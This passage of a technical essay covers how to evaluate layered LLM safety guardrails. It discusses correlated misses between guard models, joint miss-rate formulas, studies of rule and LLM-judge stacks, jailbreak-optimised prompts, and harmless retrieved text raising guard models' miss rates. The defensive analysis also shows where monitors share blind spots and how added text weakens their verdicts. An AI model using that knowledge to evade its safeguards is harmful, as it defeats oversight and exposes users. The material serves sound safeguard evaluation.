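| Topic control first | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The total is the same in both rows, but content safety appears to be as useful as topic control in one and a quarter as useful in the other. This kind of overlap is likely with the ABC bot, because a request for help making a weapon is both unsafe and unrelated to the employee handbook. A fair division of credit would have to account for every order, and NVIDIA tested only one. NVIDIA also added the input and output checks for content safety at the same time, so a reader can't tell whether one of them produced the whole 8-point gain.

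None of this affects the comparison between the first and last configurations, which end-to-end testing does well. But if the final rate fell to 95% after an update that changed several layers, the team would know that something had got worse and would still have to look for the cause.

### When tests of the parts are enough for the whole, and the reverse

Software testing theory gives a reason to use end-to-end tests and a reason not to rely on them alone. An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding whether a team has tested a program enough. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, proposed eight axioms that any good criterion should satisfy. The last two concern programs made of parts.

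Her axiom of *anticomposition* supports testing the whole. Let P and Q be two programs, and let P;Q be the program that runs P and passes its output to Q. T is a set of test inputs, and P(T) is the set of outputs that P produces from them. According to the axiom, there are cases in which

- T is adequate for P,
- P(T) is adequate for Q, but
- T is not adequate for P;Q.

She reasons that joining two programs adds complexity and interactions. Without this axiom, she argues, a team could test only the smallest modules and never test how they work together.

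Suppose the HR assistant has an input rail that masks phone numbers and an output rail that blocks confidential replies. The company runs one test in which the message contains a phone number and the output rail blocks the reply, and another in which there is no phone number and the reply goes through. Each rail has acted in one test and not in the other, so the tests look adequate for each rail. But the company hasn't tested a message with a phone number and a harmless reply. An employee then asks the assistant to update her phone number. The input rail masks the number, and the assistant saves the mask in her record instead. The output rail correctly finds nothing confidential in the confirmation, so the company has lost her number even though both rails worked as designed.

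Whether the two tests were adequate depends on the criterion. *Branch coverage* requires taking each side of every decision at least once, and the two tests do that. Weyuker notes that branch coverage doesn't satisfy her anticomposition axiom, because tests that cover every branch of P and of Q also cover every branch of P;Q. *Path coverage* is stricter and requires every route through the program, and so every combination of decisions. Two rails with two outcomes each have four combinations, and the company tried two. Anticomposition therefore matters to a company if combinations of layers can fail in ways that the individual layers don't.

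The warning comes from her axiom of *antidecomposition*. A test set can be adequate for a whole program while the data that reach one of its components are inadequate for testing that component. Her example is a program that contains a sorting routine but always passes it data that are already in order. Even testing the program on every possible input would not show whether the routine can sort. In the extreme case, the program never runs the component, so the component is never tested.

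Layered guardrails are prone to this because each layer reduces what reaches the next. If a better main model cut the HR assistant's 20 harmful answers to zero, the company could replace the output classifier with one that approves everything, and the assistant's leak rate on the same 1,000 requests would still be zero.

An output classifier that never receives a harmful answer can't let one through, so somebody who favours end-to-end tests could reply that this is harmless. But the classifier may start receiving harmful answers if the company switches to a less cautious main model. Weyuker made a similar point about a text formatter that a company tests only for secretaries writing letters and then gives to programmers. Features that are "never going to be used," she observed, "have a way of becoming used." The end-to-end suite will still run after the company switches models, but its earlier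 passes are no evidence that the classifier can catch harmful answers.

Weyuker's axioms imply that a company can't assume that adequate tests of the layers are also adequate for the application, or vice versa. She proposed the axioms as reasonable requirements and supported them with arguments and examples, but she didn't establish how often that assumption fails. The programs she considered also always gave the same output for the same input, unlike many LLMs.

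### Official and research guidance on testing safeguards together

Guidance for developers of the most advanced models is also mixed on whether to test safeguards separately or together. It mainly covers deliberate misuse, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons.

The GovAI technical report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* comes closest to the whole-application view. It recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, instead of once per model, because a model's safeguards may differ between platforms or customers. It also criticises current evaluations for concentrating on model-level safeguards and leaving out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

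The whole application can include safeguards that act over time, such as one that closes a user's account after a week of suspicious activity. End-to-end tests of single requests may not cover such a safeguard, so a company that relies on one would need longer tests, with a simulated user who keeps coming back.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, is more neutral. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, it recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards they plan to use, collect evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The requirements describe outcomes, such as preventing users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model, which fits the end-to-end view. But the evidence can include red teaming of "either all safeguards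 combined or individual components", as well as tests on existing datasets.

The institute's later guidance gives a practical reason to test components separately. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In the example, a hypothetical developer estimates how much effort it would take to get around the safeguards. The institute says evaluating all of them at once is "often practically challenging", so the developer evaluates different components separately and combines the results into an overall estimate.

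A developer can't calculate the whole application's miss rate from the miss rates of its layers alone. If an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10% of harmful cases when tested separately, together they might miss 10%, 1% or none, depending on how many of the same cases they both miss.

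## Whether layers miss the same cases

A layer's miss rate measures how many harmful cases got through, but not which ones. The *joint miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that every layer in a set misses when all of them see the same cases. To calculate it for two layers, a team needs their separate miss rates and a measure of how much their misses overlap.

### From two miss rates to a joint miss rate

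The third number is the correlation between the layers' misses. Each layer scores 1 on a harmful case it misses and 0 on one it catches. Layer 1's average score is its miss rate, p₁, and the variance of its scores is p₁(1 − p₁). Layer 2's miss rate is p₂, and the variance of its scores is p₂(1 − p₂).

Multiplying the two scores for a case gives 1 only if both layers miss it, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate, J. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, or J − p₁p₂. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ:

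ρ = (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and the joint miss rate is the product of the separate rates. A positive ρ means the joint miss rate is higher than that product.

The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. It also can't fall below zero, or below p₁ + p₂ − 1 if the rates add up to more than 100%. These limits also restrict the correlation ρ. Two layers that both miss 10% can have any correlation from −0.11 to 1. But if one misses 5% and the other 20%, the correlation can't exceed 0.46, even when the weaker layer misses every case that the stronger one misses. A correlation of 0.4 would then mean nearly complete overlap.

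If a layer catches everything in the test, its scores never vary and ρ is undefined. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that this kind of analysis is informative only about weak defences.

A harmful case gets through only if both layers miss it, but a benign request fails if either layer blocks it. If the layers wrongly block shares f₁ and f₂ of benign requests, the total is f₁ + f₂ minus the share that both block. Overlap therefore reduces false alarms, although it increases misses. The table shows two layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases and wrongly block 10% of benign ones, with the same correlation on both kinds of case for simplicity.

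| Correlation | Harmful cases both miss | Second layer's miss rate on cases the first missed | Benign cases at least one blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The third column is the second layer's conditional miss rate, which equals its standalone rate of 10% only if the two layers' misses are independent. The correlation between the layers' misses may differ from the correlation between their false blocks. Ideally, the layers would miss different harmful cases but wrongly block the same benign ones.

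All this assumes that either layer can block a request and that both judge the same case, which may not hold if an earlier layer alters what a later one receives. Some classifiers work as a cascade, in which the first stage can't block anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. A harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it, so the cascade misses fewer when both stages miss the same ones. If each stage misses 10% of harmful exchanges, the cascade misses 19% when the misses are independent and 10% when they coincide. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples.

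Published designs often assume a correlation of zero. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and gives the usual argument: if layers fail independently, an attack's chance of success is the product of their miss rates. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed seven-layer design for government chatbots, starts from the same product but warns that the layers that interpret a message's meaning are likely to fail together. It adjusts for this with

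P(correlated) = P(independent)^(1 − ρ) × P(worst layer)^ρ

This ρ is a setting that moves the estimate from the product towards the worst layer's rate, not the correlation defined above. For two layers that each miss 10%, a setting of 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of 2.0%, whereas a measured correlation of 0.3 means 3.7%. A team that put a measured correlation into the CivicShield formula would underestimate its joint misses.

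### The missile experiment

Doubts about independence go back to an experiment on ordinary software. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

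They then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so that the product rule predicts from their individual failure rates if failures are independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

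As far as Knight and Leveson could tell, the students hadn't copied each other's mistakes. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. When asked which parts had been most difficult, the students gave strikingly similar answers.

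Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application. It showed that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method is useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

### Rules and LLM judges on the same cases

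*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on guardrails. It covers agents, which are LLM applications that can use tools to do things like run commands or change a database. The layers check each proposed action before it runs, much like the execution rails in NeMo Guardrails.

Yang collected 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should be blocked, 379 allowed and 180 allowed with a warning. Five layers each judged every action, so Yang could count joint misses directly. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four were LLM judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, although an older version of Opus answered some of the requests. No attacker adapted the actions to get past the layers.

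The results for two of the pairs are below. They count a layer's request for human review as a catch.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |

The product rule works well for the rules and Opus but is wrong by a factor of almost five for the two judges. The other pairs follow the same pattern. Correlations between the rules and a judge ranged from −0.04 to 0.04, and correlations between two judges from 0.15 to 0.60.

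Opus is a good second layer behind the rules but a poor one behind Haiku, and a team that tests Opus alone would not see the difference. The rules missed 75 harmful actions, and Opus missed 7 of those, a conditional miss rate of 9%, which is close to its standalone rate of 10.5%. Haiku missed 59, and Opus missed 29 of those, or 49%. Opus's verdicts are the same in both calculations.

Suppose a company has the rules in front of Opus and replaces them with Haiku. A component test of the changed layer would show an improvement, from 75 misses to 59, but the number of harmful actions that get past both layers would rise from 7 to 29. The company could not detect this regression from the layers' separate miss rates, however precisely it measured them.

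The company wouldn't need an end-to-end test to find joint misses, though. Yang's figures come from component tests that ran every layer on the same cases, and the analysis kept each verdict, not just the totals. A team can count joint misses from its existing component tests if they already work this way, but not if it tests its input check on one dataset and its output check on another.

A team also cannot get a joint miss rate from an ordinary run that stops at the first block, because later layers never check the cases an earlier one blocked. Such a run gives the later layers' conditional miss rates. To measure their standalone rates as well, the team has to run every layer on every case and record the results without acting on them.

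Joint misses are also rare, so counting them takes a large test set. At Yang's rates, the rules and Opus would both miss about one of 100 harmful actions, and Haiku and Opus would both miss about five. With only 100 actions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Counting layers by what they are worth

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all equally good, that would give the same joint miss rate. For a stack of layers, it is

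n = ln(J) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, g = √(p₁p₂).

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 7/560 = 0.0125:

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.06

For Haiku and Opus, g is 59/560, or about 0.105, and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or about 0.052:

n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.32

The rules and Opus together are therefore equivalent to slightly more than two independent layers, and the two judges together to about one and a third. Across all the pairs, Yang found that the rules with a judge were equivalent to 1.80 to 2.13 independent layers, and two judges to 1.21 to 1.57.

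If one layer is much better than the other, the pair scores above 1 even when the better layer catches everything the weaker one does. Yang therefore reports a minimum score for each pair, which is 1.06 for the rules and Opus and 1.00 for Haiku and Opus.

The measure also doesn't reflect how good the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss 60% of harmful actions would score exactly 2 and jointly miss 36%, whereas Haiku and Opus score 1.32 and jointly miss 5.2%. The measure is useful for choosing which layers to combine, but a company deciding whether to release an update should look at the joint miss rate.

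Using judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang later tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three sets of actions. Its pairs with the other four judges scored 1.31 to 1.43, about the same as pairs of Claude models, while its pair with the rules scored 1.84.

### Whether "review" counts as a catch

Yang's layers could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" passes the decision to a person. "Review" stops the action for the time being only if somebody is there to decide. The study had no data on human reviewers, so Yang calculated every result twice, once counting "review" as stopping the action and once counting it as letting the action through.

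The difference was largest for GPT-5.5, which answered "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those answers counted as catches, by far the lowest of the five layers, and 9.8% if they counted as misses. Its misses also appeared less correlated with those of the other judges when "review" counted as a catch. When Yang added it to the three Claude judges, it caught 21 actions that all three had missed, but its answer on 8 of those was "review".

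This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favor of the layer that returned "review" most often. The main contrast remained when "review" counted as a miss, with pairs of judges scoring 1.22 to 1.44 and pairs that included the rules scoring 1.86 to 2.09.

A team should therefore decide how to count "review" before it compares two versions of a layer. Otherwise, a new guard model could appear to have a lower miss rate only because it refers more cases to people. In the HR assistant, "review" might put a message in a queue for the HR department. That counts as a catch only if the assistant holds its reply until somebody has read the message.

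### A better layer that added nothing

Yang also measured how much improving one layer helps the stack. The rules had done badly on actions involving cloud services, so Yang added a pack of cloud rules and retested the layer. With "review" counted as a miss, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, a relative reduction of 20%.

Yang took each of the four possible sets of three judges and counted the harmful actions that all three missed and an added layer caught. The totals below sum the counts from all four sets, so the same action can count more than once.

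| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Extra actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with the cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A second rule engine with 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

On the set that included the cloud actions, all four judges had already caught every action that the cloud pack newly blocked, so the pack caught nothing they had missed. The second rule engine contributed more than the pack, even though it missed six out of seven harmful actions.

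The pack even made the rules look less independent of Opus. On the cloud set, the score for the pair fell from 2.05 to 1.88, although their joint misses stayed at one. The score fell because the rules missed fewer cases, so the formula counted a larger share of their remaining misses as overlap. A team that treated any fall in this score as a regression would have rejected a harmless improvement.

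Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant, because the result comes from one pack and fewer than 20 newly caught actions. The pack could also become valuable if the company removed a judge or a judge got worse. But the result clearly shows that improving a layer doesn't always improve the application by a similar amount.

### Why judges fail together, and how secure the finding is

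Yang's measurement of the overlap between judges is much better than the explanation for it. One possible cause is that some cases are harder for every judge. As Yang notes, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that this alone can make independently written programs fail together. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of easy cases and 19% of hard ones, and half the cases are hard. Each layer misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each half, both layers miss (0.01² + 0.19²) / 2, or about 1.8% of cases, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all cases.

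To estimate how much of the judges' overlap came from difficulty, Yang scored each action by how many of the other layers got it wrong. Difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers contributed to the score and how Yang counted "review". Yang concludes that the data can't determine the share, and that the remainder isn't evidence of another shared weakness. Disguised commands might have been such a weakness, but two judges jointly missed them less often than undisguised ones.

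Another study of LLM judges found even stronger signs of shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes:

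9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about it, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Difficulty explained a much larger share in Yang, perhaps as much because Yang measured it differently as because the tasks differed. Kohli's items were not safety decisions, and many were ambiguous even to people, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to guard models. Kohli's results still make it less likely that Yang's result for judges is peculiar to one dataset.

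The other half of Yang's finding, that rules and judges miss different cases, is less certain. There were only seven joint misses, and the 95% interval for the rules and Opus ran from 1.72 to 2.48 equivalent layers. Yang also tested whether the rules and each judge were close to independent, within a limit set in advance, and no pair passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval for the odds ratio, which is 1 under independence, ran from 0.31 to 10.02. Yang therefore detected no correlation but did not show that none exists.

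The choice of cases also favoured the rules. All three sets came from the project that developed the rules. The developers had tuned them on one set and added more rules after failures on another. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions on these two sets but 52.9% on the third, which covered cloud services and similar topics.

Yang then tried 558 risky code snippets from a different research team. The rules missed 431 of them, and each of the three judges missed more than half. On a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence), the rules paired with each judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but in both cases multiplying the two miss rates would have greatly underestimated how often both layers missed the same snippet.

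An attacker who knows the rules could do worse damage by writing an action that matches none of them and trying to mislead the judge in the same text. Yang excludes this case and warns against treating a score near 2 as protection from an attack aimed at both layers.

### Guard models tested separately and together

Few developers publish results for two guard models both separately and together. Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes an open-source set of checks for agents, does. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that checks messages from users and tools for attempts to override the agent's instructions. AlignmentCheck uses an LLM (here Llama 4 Maverick) to read the agent's reasoning and actions and judge whether the agent is still doing what the user asked.

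Meta ran both checks on recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks with matching attacks. Because the recordings were fixed, neither check could change the other's input. Meta counted an attack as stopped if either check flagged it, so the combined result gives the actual share of attacks that both checks missed.

Without any checks, 17.63% of attacks succeeded. With PromptGuard, 7.53% did, with AlignmentCheck 2.89%, and with both 1.75%. Of the attacks that succeeded against the unprotected agents, PromptGuard missed 42.7% and AlignmentCheck missed 16.4%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 7.0% of these attacks, but both missed 9.9%. Multiplying the overall rates of 7.53% and 2.89% gives 0.2%, which is too low an estimate for independent checks because most of the attacks failed without help from either one.

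These figures imply a correlation of about 0.16, lower than for most of Yang's pairs of judges. On Yang's scale, the two checks count as 1.74 layers, but even complete overlap would have given 1.36 because AlignmentCheck is so much better than the other check. The two checks overlapped somewhat even though they work in very different ways. Meta used only one type of attack, so the overlap could be larger or smaller on others.

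The two layers' false alarms also overlapped, which reduced the number of tasks lost when both ran. PromptGuard alone reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed by 0.72 percentage points, and AlignmentCheck alone by 4.64 points. Together they reduced it by 5.05 points, compared with about 5.29 if their false alarms had been independent.

Anthropic found a similar benefit from combining different mechanisms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares two separate classifiers with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity that estimates whether an exchange is harmful. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get around the safeguards, the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining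 the two classifiers. These results support using different kinds of layer, but they don't show how often both layers miss the same attack, because Anthropic took a weighted average of the scores, with weights chosen on the test data, instead of letting either layer block on its own.

A second check adds less protection when it uses the same guard model as the first. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tested Llama Guard 3 on prompts only, on replies only and on both. The main model, which wrote the replies, was the largest Llama 3 model. These models are old, but comparisons of all three arrangements are rare. The table shows the share of the main model's safety violations that remained, calculated from Meta's percentages.

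| Language | Input check only | Output check only | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24% | 25% | 6% | 14% |
| French | 62% | 55% | 34% | 41% |
| German | 43% | 40% | 17% | 23% |
| Hindi | 46% | 46% | 21% | 29% |
| Italian | 66% | 66% | 44% | 52% |
| Portuguese | 49% | 43% | 21% | 35% |
| Spanish | 59% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Thai | 57% | 61% | 35% | 49% |

In every language, more violations got past both checks than would have if the checks missed cases independently. In English, the number was more than twice as high, and the two checks were equivalent to about 1.4 layers on Yang's scale. Some overlap is unsurprising because the same model checked both the prompt and the reply. The second check still removed over 40% of the English violations that the input check alone would have left.

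False refusals again overlapped. In English, the input check alone raised the main model's false-refusal rate by 95% and the output check alone by 25%. Using both raised it by 102%, less than the 120% expected if there were no overlap. A company that already had the input check could therefore add the output check with only a small increase in false refusals. Testing the output check alone would have overestimated that increase.

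Results vary widely between types of harm, which the averages don't show. For suicide and self-harm, the input check removed 62% of violations, the output check 31%, and both together 62%, so the output check added nothing. For hate, the figures were 36%, 82% and 91%, and the combined figure is slightly higher than it would be if the two checks missed cases independently. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 13 and 11 cases respectively, so either result could be due to chance. With enough cases in each category, a team could use the same comparison to find the types of harm for which its second layer catches nothing that the first misses.

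## How layers change each other's behaviour

Two layers *interact* when one changes what the other receives or does. When the rail masked an employee's phone number, for example, the assistant saved the mask in her record. Testing the other parts on her original message would not have revealed the problem, because they received the masked version. Two layers can miss the same harmful case without interacting, if each would have missed it on its own.

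Some stacks leave little room for interactions. If every layer only allows or blocks, and all of them receive the same text, the application should refuse exactly the requests that at least one layer refuses alone. Extra refusals, beyond random variation, point to an interaction. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed made this comparison on a stack of seven layers in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*

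### Seven layers around an older model

The table lists the layers in running order.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing a stretch of text that the main model rates as very improbable |
| Anomaly statistic | Blocks prompts with unusual surface features, without using a model |
| Middle probe and early probe | Block prompts based on the main model's internal activity, at a middle or an early point in the network |
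| Guard model | Classifies prompts and replies under a safety policy |
| Refusal prompt | Makes the main model readier to refuse, through its system prompt |
| Perturbation vote | Changes some characters in four copies of the prompt, gets a reply to each, and returns one from the majority (refusals or answers) |

A block by any layer is final. Alotaibi and Ahmed used Vicuna-7B-v1.5 as the main model in most of their tests and repeated the work with Llama-2-7b-chat. Both models date from 2023. They chose Vicuna because its weak protection gave them more failures to compare.

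The study's 100 harmful requests, or "behaviours", came from a public benchmark. For each request, a search optimised prompts against the safeguards in three independent runs, giving 300 attempts per layer or stack. The benign cases were 100 harmless counterparts to those requests and 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

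| Quantity | What the layers face | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability by behaviour | Different prompts, optimised separately against each layer | Whether some version of the same request gets past each layer |
| Shared failure on one prompt | The same prompt | The joint miss rate |
| Failure of the assembled stack | Prompts optimised against the whole stack | The leak rate |

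Suppose one wording of a harmful request gets past only the likelihood filter, and another gets past only the guard model. Both layers are vulnerable on that behaviour, but they don't both fail on either wording. The stack would stop both wordings, although an attacker might find a third that gets past every layer. Tests therefore need to measure each layer's vulnerability, the layers' shared failures and the whole stack's vulnerability separately.

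Most of the overlap in vulnerability came from the requests, because Vicuna complied often with some and rarely with others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations for shared vulnerability ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two independent runs against Vicuna with no added layers had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded that by more than 0.03, which is well within the variation between runs.

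Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all the layers the same 800 prompts to measure whether they failed on the same ones. The failures of the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither layer blocked anything, so both passed on Vicuna's own replies and had the same failures as Vicuna. The anomaly statistic blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786. They therefore recommend also running the prompts through the main model with no added layers, because a team could otherwise mistake two layers that block nothing for two layers with the same blind spot.

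### The assembled stack against the estimate

On Vicuna, leak rates estimated from separate layer tests were too low for every stack where a comparison was possible. Each estimate counted the behaviours on which every layer in the stack failed when tested alone.

| Stack | Strongest layer alone | Estimate from separate tests | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
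| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Anomaly statistic and perturbation vote | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The six-layer stack failed on 57% of behaviours, 10 points more than the estimate. In every pair, adding the weaker layer to the stronger one did not reduce leaks. With all seven layers, the guard model blocked almost everything. That stack failed on about 7 of 300 attempts against an estimate of about 5, which was too few failures for a useful comparison. On Llama 2, the seven-layer stack never failed, while the six-layer stack failed on 6.3% of behaviours against an estimate of 1.3%.

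Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between layers, but much of the difference could come from chance. A single run against unprotected Vicuna succeeded on about 74% of behaviours, and two runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the joint-miss formula, both would succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

Requiring success in two separate runs therefore lowers the figure by 7 points even with no added layers to interact. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. One of those pairs was the likelihood filter and the anomaly statistic, which blocked almost nothing. Requiring success in six runs would lower the figure further, so the 10-point gap is weak evidence of interaction. The gap is better evidence that a team shouldn't estimate a leak rate this way, whatever caused the error.

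The leak rates also depend on the attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed optimised the prompts by a different method, with about a thirtieth of the search effort, the guard model's failure rate rose from 3% to 19%, while the other layers' rates fell.

### Refusals that no layer produced alone

The evidence for interactions is much stronger on benign prompts. Nobody optimised these prompts, and the results were the same in all three runs. Vicuna alone refused 8 of the 100 matched benign prompts. With only one layer added, the number of refusals ranged from 8 with either of the two filters to 39 with the refusal prompt. Many of the refusals in these separate tests were of the same prompts, and 60 prompts were refused in at least one test.

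The assembled stack refused 83, including all of those 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused alone. On the OR-Bench sample, the separate tests gave 90%, while the stack refused 398 of 400 (99.5%).

Two of the layers change how the main model generates its reply, which could explain the extra refusals. The refusal prompt changes the main model's instructions, and the perturbation vote changes the text it answers. Suppose an employee asks how to kill a frozen program. With the refusal prompt alone, the main model interprets the question correctly and answers it. With the vote alone, it refuses one of the four altered copies and answers the other three, so the employee gets an answer. With both, the prompt makes the main model more likely to refuse and the alterations make the question less clear, so it might refuse three of the four copies, and the employee would get a refusal.

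Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the probes then read the internal activity of a generation that other layers have already altered. This explanation fits their design less well, because the probes check the original prompt before generation starts. The study also didn't test the refusal prompt and the vote together on benign prompts without the other layers. But the guard model is probably not the main cause, since the stack without it still refused 82 prompts, compared with 56 in the separate tests.

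The 83% figure doesn't predict how a modern application would behave, because the main model is small and old and the benign prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones. At the threshold used, the middle probe blocked under 2% of a set of ordinary instructions but 26% of the matched benign prompts. Mistaken refusals also add up across the seven layers, because any one of them can refuse a prompt. Llama 2 couldn't provide a second measurement because it refused half of the matched prompts with no added layers and all of them with the stack.

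This kind of interaction probably requires, in other applications too, a layer that alters the text or the instructions. An application with a cautious system prompt and a rail that rewrites messages might produce these extra refusals, but a stack of classifiers that only allow or block would not.

### When one layer's value depends on another

Replacing one layer can also remove the benefit of another. On the same 100 prompts, the perturbation vote cut Vicuna's failures from 76% to 54%. On a corresponding set for Llama 2, failures were 15% without the vote and 17% with it. On prompts optimised against the vote, Llama 2 failed on 42% without it and 53% with it, although that rise could be due to chance.

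The vote protects users only if the main model refuses most of the altered copies of a harmful prompt. If altering the text weakens the model's refusals, the model answers most copies and the vote selects one of those answers. A component test of the code that alters and counts the copies would pass whether the model refuses or answers most of them.

A layer's block rate can also overstate how much the layer adds to the application's safety. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 harmful prompts (64%), but the model would have refused almost all of them without the probe. The probe also has to be retrained for each main model, so it might stop working if the company switched to another.

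Sometimes an earlier layer handles a request worse than the next layer would have. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) studies models that accept both images and text, and argues that input checks refuse too much because they ignore what the main model would have said. A model may respond to a risky question with a warning or sensible advice, but it can't if an input check blocks the question first. On prompts that only look harmful, several existing input checks substantially raised the refusal rate of LLaVA 1.6, an older model. Li and Zhan were promoting their own check, which predicts from the main model's internal activity whether its reply will be harmful, but the effect they describe is easy to measure by running the blocked benign requests through the main model and counting how many it handles well.

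### Retrieved text in a guard model's input

A layer can also behave differently in an application than in its component test because the code that connects the layers gives it a different input. For example, in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application adds retrieved text to the main model's prompt, such as the handbook passages that the HR assistant looks up. NeMo's input rails run before the lookup, so a guard model there receives only the employee's message. If a developer moves the check to after the lookup, the guard model may also receive the handbook passages.

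*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much adding harmless text to a query changes guard models' verdicts. The researchers added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries and compared each model's verdicts with and without them. The passages don't make a harmful query safe, so ideally no verdict would change. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two of OpenAI's open-weight models prompted to act as guard models. For the output checks, they kept each reply the same and changed only whether the query beside it included the passages.

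| Measure | Input check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed, on average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guard models | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |

The 64% comes from 150 changed verdicts that the researchers labelled by hand, so it is less certain than the 72%. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input check. About 24% of its verdicts changed, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong. It newly missed about 22% of the harmful queries and newly caught about 2%, which raised its miss rate by roughly 19 points. A component test that used only the bare queries would not have detected this increase.

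A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes, and adding more made only a modest difference. Random passages also changed verdicts, so the problem isn't limited to documents about the query's subject.

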